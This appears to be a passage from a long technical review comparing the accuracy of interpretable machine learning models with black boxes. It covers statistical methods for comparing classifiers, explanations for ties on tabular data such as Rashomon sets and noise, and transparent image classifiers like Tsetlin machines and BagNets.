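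That seven-point gap is probably too large. If every model picks the same number of houses, the one with the highest share of correct picks also finds the largest share of the expensive houses. XGBoost and the random forest both found 77% of the expensive houses, but their reported shares of correct picks are 85% and 78%, so they must have picked different numbers of houses. The best transparent model found 74%, so three points is a safer estimate of XGBoost's lead. That is still about 160 of roughly 5,400 expensive houses, a difference that barely shows in the accuracy figures.

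A single cut-off usually pushes results towards a tie, as it may have done in the comparison between CORELS and COMPAS.

A model with a high AUC can still be poorly calibrated. In the aftershock study, only 5.4% of the cells to which the network gave a 50% or higher probability of aftershocks had them, and the two-parameter regression did no better. Both models were trained on rebalanced data, so their probabilities were far too high.

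### Datasets that are too easy or too hard

Average results depend heavily on which datasets the researchers include. In Holte's study, leaving out two datasets nearly halved the average loss in accuracy from using a one-feature rule.

The average accuracy gap between transparent models and black boxes depends on which datasets a benchmark includes. Suppose the two tie on 70 of 100 datasets, and the black box leads by five points on the other 30. Its average lead is 1.5 points. If the organisers remove the datasets where a simple model does as well as any other, perhaps because they want to compare neural networks with boosted trees, the average rises to five points. Both averages are correct, but neither shows how often a lender or hospital would face a problem like one of the 30.

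Researchers can also make a dataset easier by dropping difficult cases. Kapoor and Narayanan cite work on autism prediction that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Leaving them out makes every model look more accurate than it would be in a clinic. It probably also makes the models look more alike, since they have little room to differ when nearly all the cases are clear. Models can also tie when outcomes are very hard to predict, as with complications after weight-loss surgery.

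### Why "not significantly different" doesn't mean equal

Suppose researchers test a black box and a transparent model on the same 1,000 cases. On 920 cases, both are right or both are wrong. On the other 80, the black box alone is right on 45 and the transparent model alone is right on 35. The black box leads by 10 cases, or 1.0 percentage point.

The cases where they agree contribute nothing to this difference, so the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the other 80. If $b$ and $c$ are the two counts and $n$ is the number of cases, the standard error is

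$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}=\frac{\sqrt{80-0.1}}{1000}\approx 0.0089$$

or 0.89 points. The 95% interval is 1.0 ± 1.75, or from about −0.75 to 2.75 points. Pairing makes a large difference here. If both models were right about 80% of the time and had separate test sets of 1,000, the interval would be twice as wide.

The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes/no results, gives a p-value of about 0.26. But the interval also includes a black-box lead of 2.5 points, so the data don't show that the models are equal.

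An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. Researchers choose a margin, say two points, then test whether the true lead is below +2 and whether it is above −2, each at the 5% level. This amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. Here that interval runs from −0.47 to 2.47, so the test can't establish parity. A three-point margin would contain the whole interval, which is why researchers must choose the margin before they see the results.

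With 4,000 cases in the same proportions, the black box alone would be right on 180 and the transparent model alone on 140. The 90% interval would run from 0.26 to 1.74, so the models would pass the two-point test. The 95% interval would run from 0.12 to 1.88, so the difference would also be statistically significant. The black box would be slightly better, but by an amount the researchers had decided in advance was too small to matter.

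For classifiers, *Contextual One-Class Classification in Data Streams* (2019) suggests a margin of one percentage point, but accepts that it may vary by field. This margin is demanding because, if the models disagreed on 8% of cases, a comparison would need about 2,200 cases to meet it even with an observed difference of zero.

Many studies don't report the uncertainty in their comparisons. Nine of the 12 civil war studies had no significance test or other measure of uncertainty. One of the 12 had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data, and its reported AUC of 0.85 had a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95.

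### Why more folds don't mean more evidence

Researchers often run cross-validation, record the difference between two models in each fold and apply an ordinary t-test to the differences. That test assumes the differences are independent. But in ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight-ninths of their cases, so an oddity in the data can affect nearly every fold.

Repeating cross-validation with new random splits makes the problem worse. Suppose ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation give 100 differences, with a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of 3. The ordinary standard error is 3/√100, or 0.3, so the lead looks more than three standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.001. With enough repetitions, almost any lead would look significant, even though the researchers had added no new cases.

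*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) describes a correction by Nadeau and Bengio that allows for the overlap. It adds a term for the ratio of test cases to training cases, which is 1/9 here:

$$3\times\sqrt{\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{9}}\approx 1.04$$

The lead is now less than one standard error from zero, and the p-value is about 0.34. The second term stays at 1/9 no matter how many times the researchers repeat the process.

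The correction is approximate. Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no unbiased estimate of the variance of cross-validation exists, as *A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators* (2013) notes. But the correction can change a conclusion. In a worked example in *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), the ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.000055 and the corrected test gives 0.091.

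Baygin and colleagues add that researchers must count independent units. If 600 brain recordings come from 30 people and the claim is about new patients, the sample size is 30, and each person's recordings must all stay on the same side of every train-test split.

### Do people understand the transparent model?

An accuracy tie is a good reason to choose the transparent model only if its users can understand it. Most comparisons assume they can. Bell and colleagues tested this assumption with 168 people who worked in education and 168 in property. Each participant saw one black box and one transparent model, either a decision tree or a linear regression. Some of the black boxes came with SHAP explanations, which show how much each feature contributed to a single prediction.

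Participants had to predict the model's output for a student or house and name the feature that had the most influence on the model overall. Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of model on either task in either setting. Participants also rated the transparent models as more confusing. When they saw a tree, many picked the feature at its root or at one of its end points as the most important, despite instructions to the contrary.

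Bell and colleagues' data don't establish the "no difference" they report. On the second task in the education survey, participants chose the right feature 147 times out of 160 with a black box and 137 times out of 160 with a transparent model. The published test implies that 19 people were right only with the black box and nine only with the transparent model. The 95% interval for the black boxes' lead, calculated by the method above, runs from about zero to 13 percentage points. This is reasonable evidence against a large advantage for transparent models on this task.

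The tasks were also limited. Everyone saw a list of the most important features, even with the black box, so people could name the top feature without understanding how the model worked. Nobody had to check the whole computation or find a mistake in it, such as the asthma effect in the pneumonia data. The study therefore measured only how well people could guess a model's output, which is a different skill from following its computation. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that a tree or a formula is automatically clear to the people who use it.

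### What a sound comparison reports

- How the researchers chose the datasets and cases, and whether they did so before seeing any results.
- The inputs and tuning each model received, with a strong rival on both sides.
- Evidence that they filled gaps, selected features and set thresholds using only the training data.
- Ranking, calibration and a measure that fits the decision at hand.
- The paired difference with its interval, and the margin they set in advance for calling the models equal.
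- Who needs to understand the model, and how well those people did when someone tested them.

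## Why do simple and complex models often tie on tabular data?

Even in careful comparisons, a readable model often comes within a point or two of the best black box, though on some datasets it falls far behind. Researchers have offered four main explanations for the ties: no model can predict some outcomes, many different models perform well, extra complexity brings diminishing returns, and the columns already contain the useful structure. Each explanation would lead us to expect ties on different datasets.

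### Errors that no model can avoid

Suppose 100 people have identical records and 60 of them reoffend. A model's only input is the records, so it has to make the same prediction for all 100. If it predicts that they will reoffend, it makes 40 mistakes. If it predicts that they won't, it makes 60. No model can make fewer than 40 mistakes on this group.

Angelino and colleagues use this fact to shorten CORELS's search for the best rule list. They group people who meet exactly the same conditions and prove that, for any list $d$ with $K$ rules,

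$$R(d)\ \ge\ \sum_u \theta_u+\lambda K$$

Here $R$ is the training error plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each rule, and $\theta_u$ is the number of people in group $u$ with that group's rarer outcome, divided by the number of people in the whole dataset. The bound is stated for rule lists, but without the penalty, the same reasoning covers the training error of any yes/no model that uses only those columns.

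For example, take 350 people in three groups. In the first group, 60 of 100 reoffend; in the second, 30 of 200; in the third, all 50. Any model must make at least 40 + 30 + 0 = 70 mistakes, or 20%. A short rule list that predicts reoffending for the first and third groups reaches this minimum, and a neural network could at best match it.

The minimum depends on what the data record. If the file also listed employment, the group of 100 might split into 60 people, 55 of whom reoffend, and 40 people, 5 of whom do. The unavoidable mistakes would fall from 40 to 10. If a table gives everyone's income to the dollar, perhaps no two records match. The minimum is then zero, even though the outcomes are no easier to predict. On most tables, therefore, the minimum doesn't show how much of the error is irreducible.

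Noise also narrows the gap between models. If chance reverses a share $\rho$ of the outcomes, a model whose error rate was $L$ now has an expected error rate of

$$\rho+(1-2\rho)L$$

With $\rho=0.3$, error rates of 5% and 15% become 32% and 36%, so a ten-point gap shrinks to four points. If noise explains the ties, gaps should be smaller on less predictable outcomes, but a large enough test should still detect them. The Kentucky data fit this, since XGBoost had a small, consistent lead in predicting re-offending. The Georgia parole data fit less well, because XGBoost beat LASSO by four AUC points on a similarly noisy outcome.

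Whether models tie also depends on the measure. If 60% of a group reoffend, forecasts of 51%, 60% and 95% all lead to the same 40 mistakes per 100 people, but only the 60% forecast is calibrated. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, argues that flexible methods can therefore give distinctly better probabilities and rankings even when their error rates are similar to those of older methods.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

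A large public contest, reported by Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues in 2020, tested how much complex models could add when outcomes are hard to predict. The organisers gave 160 teams thousands of facts about American children and their families, collected from the children's birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

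The organisers compared the entries with a linear or logistic regression that used only four variables. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than this benchmark. Even for the two most predictable outcomes, grades and material hardship, they explained only about a fifth of the variation between children.

We would expect this if most of the variation were irreducible, but the contest can't establish that it was. The teams had data on only about 2,000 families, with far more columns than families, so there may have been patterns that no method could find in a sample this small.

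### Many models nearly as good as the best

Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon* tells the same crime from several conflicting points of view. Breiman borrowed the title for cases where many different models fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set formally as

$$\hat R_{\text{set}}(\mathcal F,\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

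Here $\mathcal F$ is a class of models, such as all decision trees of depth seven, $\hat L$ is the training loss, $\hat f$ is the model with the lowest loss and $\theta$ is the margin. If the best tree misclassifies 30% of cases and $\theta$ is 0.05, every tree with an error of 35% or less is in the set. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that is in the set.

Their argument is that a large set probably contains a simple model. In one version, the simple models are scattered at random through the complex class. If a share $r$ of the complex class is good and there are $m$ simple models, the chance that at least one simple model is good is about

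$$1-(1-r)^m$$

With $r$ at 1%, 459 simple models are enough for a 99% chance that at least one is good. Semenova and colleagues call the random scattering artificial. A more realistic version instead assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it and that the loss changes smoothly from one model to the next. They accept that most of the conditions behind their theorems are hard to check on real data.

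They looked for the predicted pattern in 38 classification datasets. They ran logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines on each, and estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 trees of depth seven for each fold. Whenever the ratio was large, the five methods performed within about five points of one another. When it was small, the methods sometimes tied and sometimes differed widely. A tie between methods therefore only suggests that the Rashomon set is large.

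Five points is a generous definition of similar performance, since most of the gaps researchers argue about are smaller. The measured ratios also make random scattering a doubtful explanation. The "large" ones were around $10^{-37}$ or $10^{-38}$ per cent. At the higher figure, the formula above would require nearly $5\times10^{39}$ simple models for a 99% chance of a good one. By comparison, CORELS had about 25 billion possible five-rule lists for the Broward County data. Semenova and colleagues note that correlated features or a badly chosen class can make the ratio look too small. Still, if simple models are often good, they must be far more common among the good models than they would be if scattered at random.

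### 350 logistic regressions for re-offending

Ning, Ong and colleagues (2022), in *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning*, sampled a Rashomon set of models fitted to the Broward County records. The models used six yes/no facts about each of 7,214 people: age (20 or under), sex, race, prior offences, juvenile offences and the current charge. The team fitted the best logistic regression, repeatedly changed its weights at random and kept versions whose loss was within 5% of the lowest. Their final sample contained 350 models.

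They wanted to know whether race was important for predicting re-offending in general or only in the best-fitting model, where it ranked second. Dong and Rudin had earlier concluded that explanations of a single model overstated the importance of race.

The 350 models show that very different weights can fit these data about equally well. But they all use the same six facts, so none is much simpler than the others. The sample therefore doesn't show that a simple model can match a complex one.

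A 5% margin can also be wider than it sounds when outcomes are noisy. In these data, 48% of people reoffended, and predicting a 48% risk for everyone gives a log loss of 0.692. If the best model had a log loss of 0.65, a model with a log loss of 0.683 would still fall within the margin, even though it would lose about three-quarters of the best model's advantage over predicting the same risk for everyone.

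### How noise could lead analysts to simpler models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, connect noise to the Rashomon set in four steps:

- Noise in the outcomes makes a model's loss more variable. For a yes/no error, the variance is $L(1-L)$, so raising the error rate from 10% to 26% raises the variance from 0.09 to 0.19.
- With more variance, performance on the training data becomes a worse guide to performance on new cases.
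- An analyst notices this in cross-validation and switches to a simpler class of models.
- A larger share of the models in the simpler class are good, so an even simpler good model may be easy to find.

They tested the middle of this path by reversing some of the outcomes in four real datasets. As they added more of this noise, CART trees of a given depth did worse on new cases relative to training cases, and cross-validation selected shallower trees. It also selected fewer trees for gradient boosting.

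For the last step, they measured the share of good models on 19 datasets and found that it fell as decision trees got deeper or linear models used more features. They also prove the same result for decision trees, assuming that each leaf of a good tree classifies clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly and that some features are bad predictors. These findings help with the problem of the tiny ratios because they suggest that good models are more concentrated in the simple classes.

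In another experiment, they reversed up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets and counted the good trees of depth four. On average, the number of good trees rose with noise. The COMPAS and FICO datasets, which are already noisy, had more good trees than cleaner datasets such as Monk 1. Some of the increase occurs because reversing 25% of outcomes halves the expected gap in accuracy between any two models. A tree that was eight points worse than the best would then be four points worse, which is within a five-point margin.

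The bigger limitation is that the experiment compared each tree with the best tree of the same depth. Thousands of small trees can be nearly as good as the best small tree and still predict less accurately than boosting. The argument relies on the third step to close this gap, but an analyst with noisy data can also keep the complex method and regularize it, for instance by using fewer boosted trees. Analysts have to test on each dataset whether the simpler class then predicts as well.

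Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mainly on experiments and that their classification results cover only error rates. They still conclude that it is a "false premise" that black boxes are likely to be more accurate. Their experiments make ties on noisy data more plausible but don't establish that broader conclusion.

### Diminishing returns

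Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argues that simple methods find the largest patterns first and leave only small gains for complex ones. He took ten datasets at random from a larger collection and compared linear discriminant analysis, an early method that classifies cases by a weighted sum of their features, with the best result he could find in the literature. If $m_0$ is the error rate from always guessing the commonest class, $m_L$ the linear method's error rate and $m_T$ the best one, the linear method's share of the achievable improvement is

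$$\frac{m_0-m_L}{m_0-m_T}$$

These are the results for eight of the datasets, leaving out two simulated ones:

| Dataset | Commonest class, error | Linear, error | Best, error | Linear method's share of the gain | Linear error ÷ best error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image segmentation | 76.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 91% | 5.9 |
| Satellite images | 75.8% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 89% | 1.9 |
| Vehicle outlines | 75.0% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 88% | 1.5 |
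| DNA splice sites | 47.5% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 95% | 1.7 |
| Congressional votes | 38.6% | 4.6% | 2.7% | 95% | 1.7 |
| Breast cancer | 34.5% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 96% | 1.5 |
| Diabetes | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% | 1.1 |
| Heart disease | 56.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 100% | 1.0 |

The linear method achieved at least 85% of the possible improvement on all ten examples. Friedman, replying to Hand, noted from the same figures that its error rate was at least 45% higher than the best method's in more than half of them. He wrote that if a postcode reader makes twice as many mistakes, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail. In *Rejoinder*, Hand accepted that the ratio of errors might be the sensible measure in that case.

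Friedman's measure is usually closer to what matters to a user, because nobody would otherwise guess the most common class every time. He also concedes that picking the best of many published results makes the complex methods look better than they are, by an unknown amount. The three largest absolute gaps, of about seven points each, are all on measurements taken from images. On the other five datasets, the linear method is at most 2.4 points behind.

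Hand illustrates the mechanism with a regression. Suppose every feature has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and 0.5 with every other feature. With $d$ features, the share of variance left unexplained is

$$V(d)=1-\frac{0.25\,d}{1+0.5(d-1)}$$

The first feature explains 25% of the variance, the second adds 8.3 percentage points and the third 4.2. Each is equally informative alone, but the later ones mostly repeat information from the earlier ones. Friedman objects that gains shrink this way for every method, old or new. The shrinking gains help explain why models with few features do well, but they don't show whether a linear model can match a nonlinear one.

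Hand also describes the "flat maximum", where changing the weights of strongly correlated features barely changes the ranking of cases. If ten standardised features all have correlations of 0.9 with one another, their plain average has a correlation of at least 0.91 with any other average that uses non-negative weights. This could be one reason scores with small whole-number points can predict well. The guarantee is much weaker when the features are weakly correlated.

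### A bank's customers change

Small gains in accuracy may also fail to last. Hand used data on unsecured two-year loans from a large British bank. He trained a linear classifier and a decision tree on 2,500 of the first 5,000 customers, then tracked both models' performance up to the 60,000th. The tree was better at first, but its advantage had begun to fade by around the 40,000th customer. The bank could not have used either model until about then, because it had to wait two years to learn how the training loans turned out.

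This is one example, and the more complex model was a single tree. Stine, in *Comment*, agrees that simple models go a long way but had expected Hand to supply more cases of complex models failing. Friedman sees no general reason for older methods to cope better with change, because analysts can constrain a modern method as much as they like. He recommends constraining it more than cross-validation indicates when the population may shift. A fair test would compare a simple model with a black box tuned this way, on data from later customers.

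### Structure already in the columns

People often do much of the modelling before they train an algorithm. The external risk estimate in the FICO file, the kidney donor index and the summed stress changes in the aftershock study are examples.

If such summaries explain the ties, replacing them with the underlying records should help black boxes more than transparent models. The evidence is indirect. Neural networks given full hospital records only modestly outperformed logistic regression on the same records. A cleaner test would remove the external risk estimate from the FICO data, add the credit history behind it and rerun both kinds of model.

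### Where the gap reopens

Complex models have more room to outperform simple ones when the data has little noise, but they don't always do so. On Holte's chess data, a decision tree was almost always right and a one-feature rule was much less accurate. The tree was readable, so high accuracy on that data required more than one feature but not a black box.

Strong interactions between features better predict where additive models will struggle, as they did on the bike rental, Higgs and Year datasets. Higgs and Year also have enough rows for a flexible model to learn complicated patterns.

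Larger samples can help show whether a tie comes from noise or from too little data. More rows can't remove irreducible error, but they can let a flexible model learn patterns it would miss in a small sample. XGBoost had no consistent lead over logistic regression in the weight-loss registry, whereas a transformer did lead in the much larger registry covering many kinds of operations. The outcomes and inputs also differed, so sample size may not explain the different results.

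Results from tabular foundation models also count against the noise explanation. TabICLv2 beat both the explainable boosting machine and CatBoost on the same collections where those two nearly tied, so at least some of the error they shared was avoidable. Their near-ties therefore don't show that both were close to the limit set by noise.

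## How accurate are fully transparent classifiers on raw pixels?

Each column of a table already means something, such as age or missed payments, but a pixel records only the brightness or colour of one spot. An image classifier therefore has to work out what the pixels show together. This section covers how accurately a model can do that if a person can read every step from pixel to label.

Most of the evidence comes from three datasets. MNIST has 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, each 32 pixels square. ImageNet's standard test uses larger photographs in 1,000 categories, so random guessing is right 0.1% of the time, compared with 10% on the other two.

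### Why a fixed weight for each pixel fails

A linear classifier scores each class by a weighted sum of the pixels' brightness and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose the weights for the digit 1 are one along a vertical stroke, two pixels wide and 20 high, and zero everywhere else. A 1 drawn exactly there scores 40, but the same 1 drawn three pixels further right scores zero.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training images, has the same problem. The original stroke and the shifted one don't overlap, so the two images differ in 80 pixels. A blank image differs from the original in only 40, so it counts as a closer match than the shifted 1.

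The other transparent models don't solve this. An additive model can fit a curve for each pixel, but if pixels are only black or white, each curve takes only two values, so the model is a linear classifier. A decision tree checks a few pixels and ignores the rest. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) makes the same point about chess, where a tree that hasn't checked all 64 squares may have missed a queen.

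Pixel-by-pixel models do fairly well on MNIST because its creators centred the digits and scaled them to a similar size. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports 82.0% accuracy from comparing each image with the average image of each digit. If the comparison uses squared distance, this is a linear classifier whose weights come from averaging. Training the weights instead works better, with Yann LeCun and colleagues reporting 88% in 1998. A nearest-neighbour classifier reaches 97.1%, slightly more than the 96.7% of a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units.

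In CIFAR-10 photographs, a dog can appear anywhere in the frame, in any pose and against any background. In 2011, Adam Coates, Honglak Lee and Andrew Ng cited an accuracy of about 37% for a linear classifier on the raw pixels. A deep network called Wide ResNet reaches 96.0%, according to *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017).

### Clauses that slide across the image

Convolutional neural networks handle shifted objects by sliding small learned filters across the image. *The Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, Glimsdal and colleagues, 2019) does the same with logical rules. The program first turns every pixel black or white. It then learns clauses, each listing some pixels in a 10 × 10 patch that must contain ink and some that must be blank. A 10 × 10 patch fits into an MNIST image in 361 positions, and a clause matches the image if it matches the patch at any position the clause allows.

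One clause for the digit 0 describes the upper right of the ring. It matches only patches at horizontal positions 9 to 17 and vertical positions 1 to 6 that have ink along part of a curve and blank pixels around it. If someone writes the 0 two pixels further right, the clause can still match.

Each clause votes for or against one digit, and the digit with the highest total wins:

$$v=\sum_j w_j^{+}C_j^{+}-\sum_j w_j^{-}C_j^{-}$$

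Here $C_j$ is 1 if clause $j$ matches and 0 otherwise, $w_j$ is the clause's weight, and the plus and minus signs mark clauses that vote for and against the digit.

To learn the clauses, the program keeps a counter, called a Tsetlin automaton, for every condition a clause could include. A condition belongs to the clause when its counter is in the upper half of its range. For a clause that votes for 0, the updates work like this:

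- If the image is a 0 and the clause matches, the program picks one matching patch at random. Counters for conditions that are true in that patch go up by one. The others go down by one with probability $1/s$, where $s$ is a setting.
- If the image is a 0 and the clause doesn't match, each counter goes down by one with probability $1/s$. Over time the clause loses conditions and matches more images.
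- If the image is another digit and the clause matches, the program raises the counters of missing conditions that are false in the patch. Once one of these conditions joins the clause, the clause no longer matches there.

The program updates only some clauses each time. When the image is a 0, it updates each clause that votes for 0 with probability $(T-v)/2T$, where $v$ is the current vote and $T$ is the target. With a vote of 6,000 and a target of 10,000, the probability is 20%. The probability falls to zero as the vote reaches the target, so the clauses don't all learn the same common pattern.

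With 8,000 clauses per digit, the machine averaged 99.33% on MNIST. A simple convolutional network scored 99.06%, and the best deep networks in the comparison scored 99.60%. Sliding the clauses seems to matter a lot. With 2,000 clauses per digit, *torchtsetlin* (Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo, 2026) reports 97.90% for clauses that cover the whole image and 99.11% for sliding ones. That reduces the errors on the 10,000 test images from about 210 to 89, although the second machine also weighted its clauses.

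CIFAR-10 is much harder for these machines. A single convolutional Tsetlin machine usually reaches 60% to 70% accuracy, according to *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* (2025). In *The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep* (2025), Granmo, Abdelwahab and colleagues tested a newer version that can pass messages between clauses. It reached 70.28%, compared with 66.42% for an ordinary convolutional one. The test didn't use message passing, so the gain probably came from giving the newer machine the images in more than one form.

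The best result is 82.8%, from Grønningsæter, Smørvik and Granmo (2024), in *An Optimized Toolbox for Advanced Image Processing with Tsetlin Machine Composites*. They trained 22 machines on differently processed copies of the images, such as edge maps and thresholded colours, then put the machines' votes on a common scale and added them up. The best single machine scored 75.4%.

Wide ResNet's 96.0% is therefore 13 points higher. Grønningsæter and colleagues report 99.9% for a Vision Transformer, a large attention-based network, although its developers reported 99.5%. The developers also trained it on a huge collection of other images, so Wide ResNet is the fairer comparison.

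### Can anyone read a million clauses?

Each of the 22 machines has 64,000 clauses, for a total of at least 1.4 million. At ten seconds per clause, reading them all would take nearly 4,000 hours, or about two working years. Cutting each machine to 2,000 clauses lowers accuracy only to 79.5%, but still leaves at least 44,000 to read. On MNIST, 250 clauses per digit are enough for 98.82% accuracy, and a person could read all 2,500 in a day.

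In *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine*, Shende, Granmo and colleagues (2025) write that individual clauses can't explain a prediction unless the reader also considers how they interact. Their model used 25,000 clauses to recognise seven attributes in photographs of faces, such as whether the person is smiling. Its F1 score was 86.56%, compared with 88.07% for a standard deep network.

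Researchers combined this model's clauses into pictures to make it easier to interpret. For a whole class, the picture is only approximate, because one clause can match at many positions. These pictures are summaries made after the fact, much like the black-box explanations Rudin objects to. A Tsetlin machine does have one advantage in that an auditor can look up exactly which clauses matched an image and how they voted.

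Logic gate networks, which consist entirely of simple two-input operations such as AND and OR, make the problem even clearer. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) reached 86.29% on CIFAR-10, higher than any Tsetlin machine here, with 61 million gates. Earlier versions that didn't slide across the image, in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022), scored between 51% and 62%. Each gate is easy to understand, but checking all 61 million at one per second would take almost two years nonstop.

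The 82.8% and the 86.29% therefore both come from black boxes with very simple parts.

### Fixed wavelets and dictionaries of patches

Another approach is to turn the pixels into better inputs with a fixed formula and then use a simple classifier. A scattering transform does this with wavelets, which are small wave-shaped filters that respond to stripes of a certain width and direction. It calculates two kinds of features:

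$$|x*\psi_1|*\phi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big||x*\psi_1|*\psi_2\big|*\phi$$

Here $x$ is the image, $*$ means sliding a filter across it, $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ are wavelets and $\phi$ takes a local average. If the average covers about 16 pixels, moving a stroke by three pixels changes the features only slightly. The designers choose the filters in advance, so this part of the model is not fitted to the data.

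Every feature has an exact formula, but few people could say what it means when a photograph's response to one wavelet itself responds strongly to another. There are also many features. In *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (2019), the scattering transform represents each ImageNet photograph with 1,539 values at each point of a 14 × 14 grid, or about 300,000 numbers.

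The best-known CIFAR-10 results for scattering don't use a readable classifier. *Scaling the Scattering Transform* quotes an accuracy of 82.3%. *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (2014) explains that this figure comes from a Gaussian support vector machine, which compares each new image with many stored ones through a nonlinear formula. A neural network on top of the wavelets reaches 84.7%, and a deeper convolutional one reaches 93.1%.

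Scattering with a linear classifier gets 26.1% accuracy on ImageNet. An earlier paper, *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (2018), reported 17.4% for a similar combination. AlexNet, the deep network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, scores 56.9%.

A dictionary of image patches is easier to inspect. Coates, Lee and Ng cut small patches out of the CIFAR-10 training images, grouped similar ones and kept 4,000 typical patches. They described each image by how closely its patches resembled the typical ones. A linear classifier on this description reached 79.6% accuracy, more than double the 37% for a linear classifier on raw pixels, so most of the gain came from the description. A person can view every patch and every weight, but there are 160,000 weights, one for each combination of 4,000 patches, four image quarters and ten classes.

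In the 2019 scattering paper, adding a learned dictionary also improved accuracy on ImageNet, raising it above AlexNet's. But the paper's model used a neural network as its final classifier, and its dictionary entries are patterns of wavelet responses, which are harder to recognise than pieces of a photograph.

### From ten digits to a thousand categories

The table compares the most accurate roughly readable model on each dataset with a strong neural network. The comparison favors the readable models because it counts the 22 Tsetlin machines and the 300,000 wavelet features as roughly readable.

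| Dataset | Roughly readable model | Neural network | Gap | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional Tsetlin machine, 99.3% | Two deep networks combined, 99.6% | 0.3 points | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 22 Tsetlin machines, 82.8% | Wide ResNet, 96.0% | 13.2 points | 4.3 |
| ImageNet | Linear classifier on wavelet features, 26.1% | ResNet-200, 78.3% | 52.2 points | 3.4 |

The gap in percentage points grows at each step. The error ratio is lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 only because ResNet-200, whose score is from 2017 or earlier, still made many mistakes. Newer networks exceed 90% accuracy, which would put the ratio above 7.

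Researchers have put far more work into neural networks than into readable image models, so these gaps are probably larger than transparency requires. But better tuning or inputs, which sometimes closed a gap of a few points on tabular data, seem very unlikely to close a gap of 50 points.

MNIST is too easy to show whether transparent models can match black boxes on images, since even a nearest-neighbour classifier scores 97%.

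### BagNets and prototype networks

BagNets do much better on ImageNet while keeping part of the computation readable. A BagNet cuts the photograph into small overlapping patches, scores each patch for every category and averages the scores:

$$s_c=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} g_c(x_p)$$

Here $x_p$ is patch $p$, $P$ is the number of patches and $g_c$ gives the evidence for category $c$. A reader can see exactly how much each patch contributed. For example, most of the evidence for "tench", a kind of fish, might come from patches showing fingers, because anglers often hold up their catch.

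*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019) measures top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as right if the true category is among the model's five best guesses. BagNets score 80.5% with patches 17 pixels wide and about 87.6% with patches 33 pixels wide. AlexNet scores 80.1%, ResNet-200 scores 94.2%, and the linear classifier on wavelet features scores 44.7%.

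The formula looks like an additive model with patches in place of columns, but $g_c$ is a deep network. It has 867 inputs even for the smaller patches (17 × 17 pixels in three colours), so a person can't plot it as a curve. A reader can tell that a patch of fingers counted towards "tench" but can't follow how the network got from those pixels to that score.

Prototype networks have a similar limitation. Rudin and Joanna Radin, in their article about the FICO challenge, cite them as evidence that interpretability doesn't have to reduce accuracy in computer vision. A prototype network compares parts of a new image with stored parts of training images, such as the head of a particular bird, and adds up the similarities. The user can see which stored parts matched and how much each one counted. But the network measures similarity between lists of numbers that a deep network computes from the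 pixels, and nobody can follow that computation. If a prototype network is as accurate as an ordinary deep network, it shows that the last step of a black box can be made readable with little loss of accuracy, but not that a model readable from pixel to label would do as well.

### Classifiers that language models write

Language models can now write image features as code, which might produce inputs that are both useful and readable. Poesia and Sampaio tested this with a decision tree. Their program finds the end point of the tree with the most training errors, tells a language model which classes are mixed up there, and asks for Python functions that could separate them. It keeps the function that gives the best split and repeats the process.

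For instance, at an end point that mixed up 5s and 8s, the program chose a function that counts ink pixels with only one inked neighbour, which are the loose ends of strokes. A 5 has loose ends and a closed 8 has few or none, wherever the digit is on the page.

This method reached 96.91% accuracy on MNIST, although the language model received no images. A random forest on raw pixels got 95.6%, and the better of two deep networks got 98.8%. However, the method's final predictor is a forest of 500 trees that can use up to 1,000 functions. A person can read the functions but can't follow how the forest combines them, so the predictor isn't transparent.

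The readable inputs did help explain one failure. Poesia and Sampaio trained a model to tell land birds from water birds. It correctly classified every land bird photographed on land, but only 84% of those photographed against water. For one mistake they examined, the descriptions of two of the three most influential functions mentioned vegetation, so the model was relying partly on the background.

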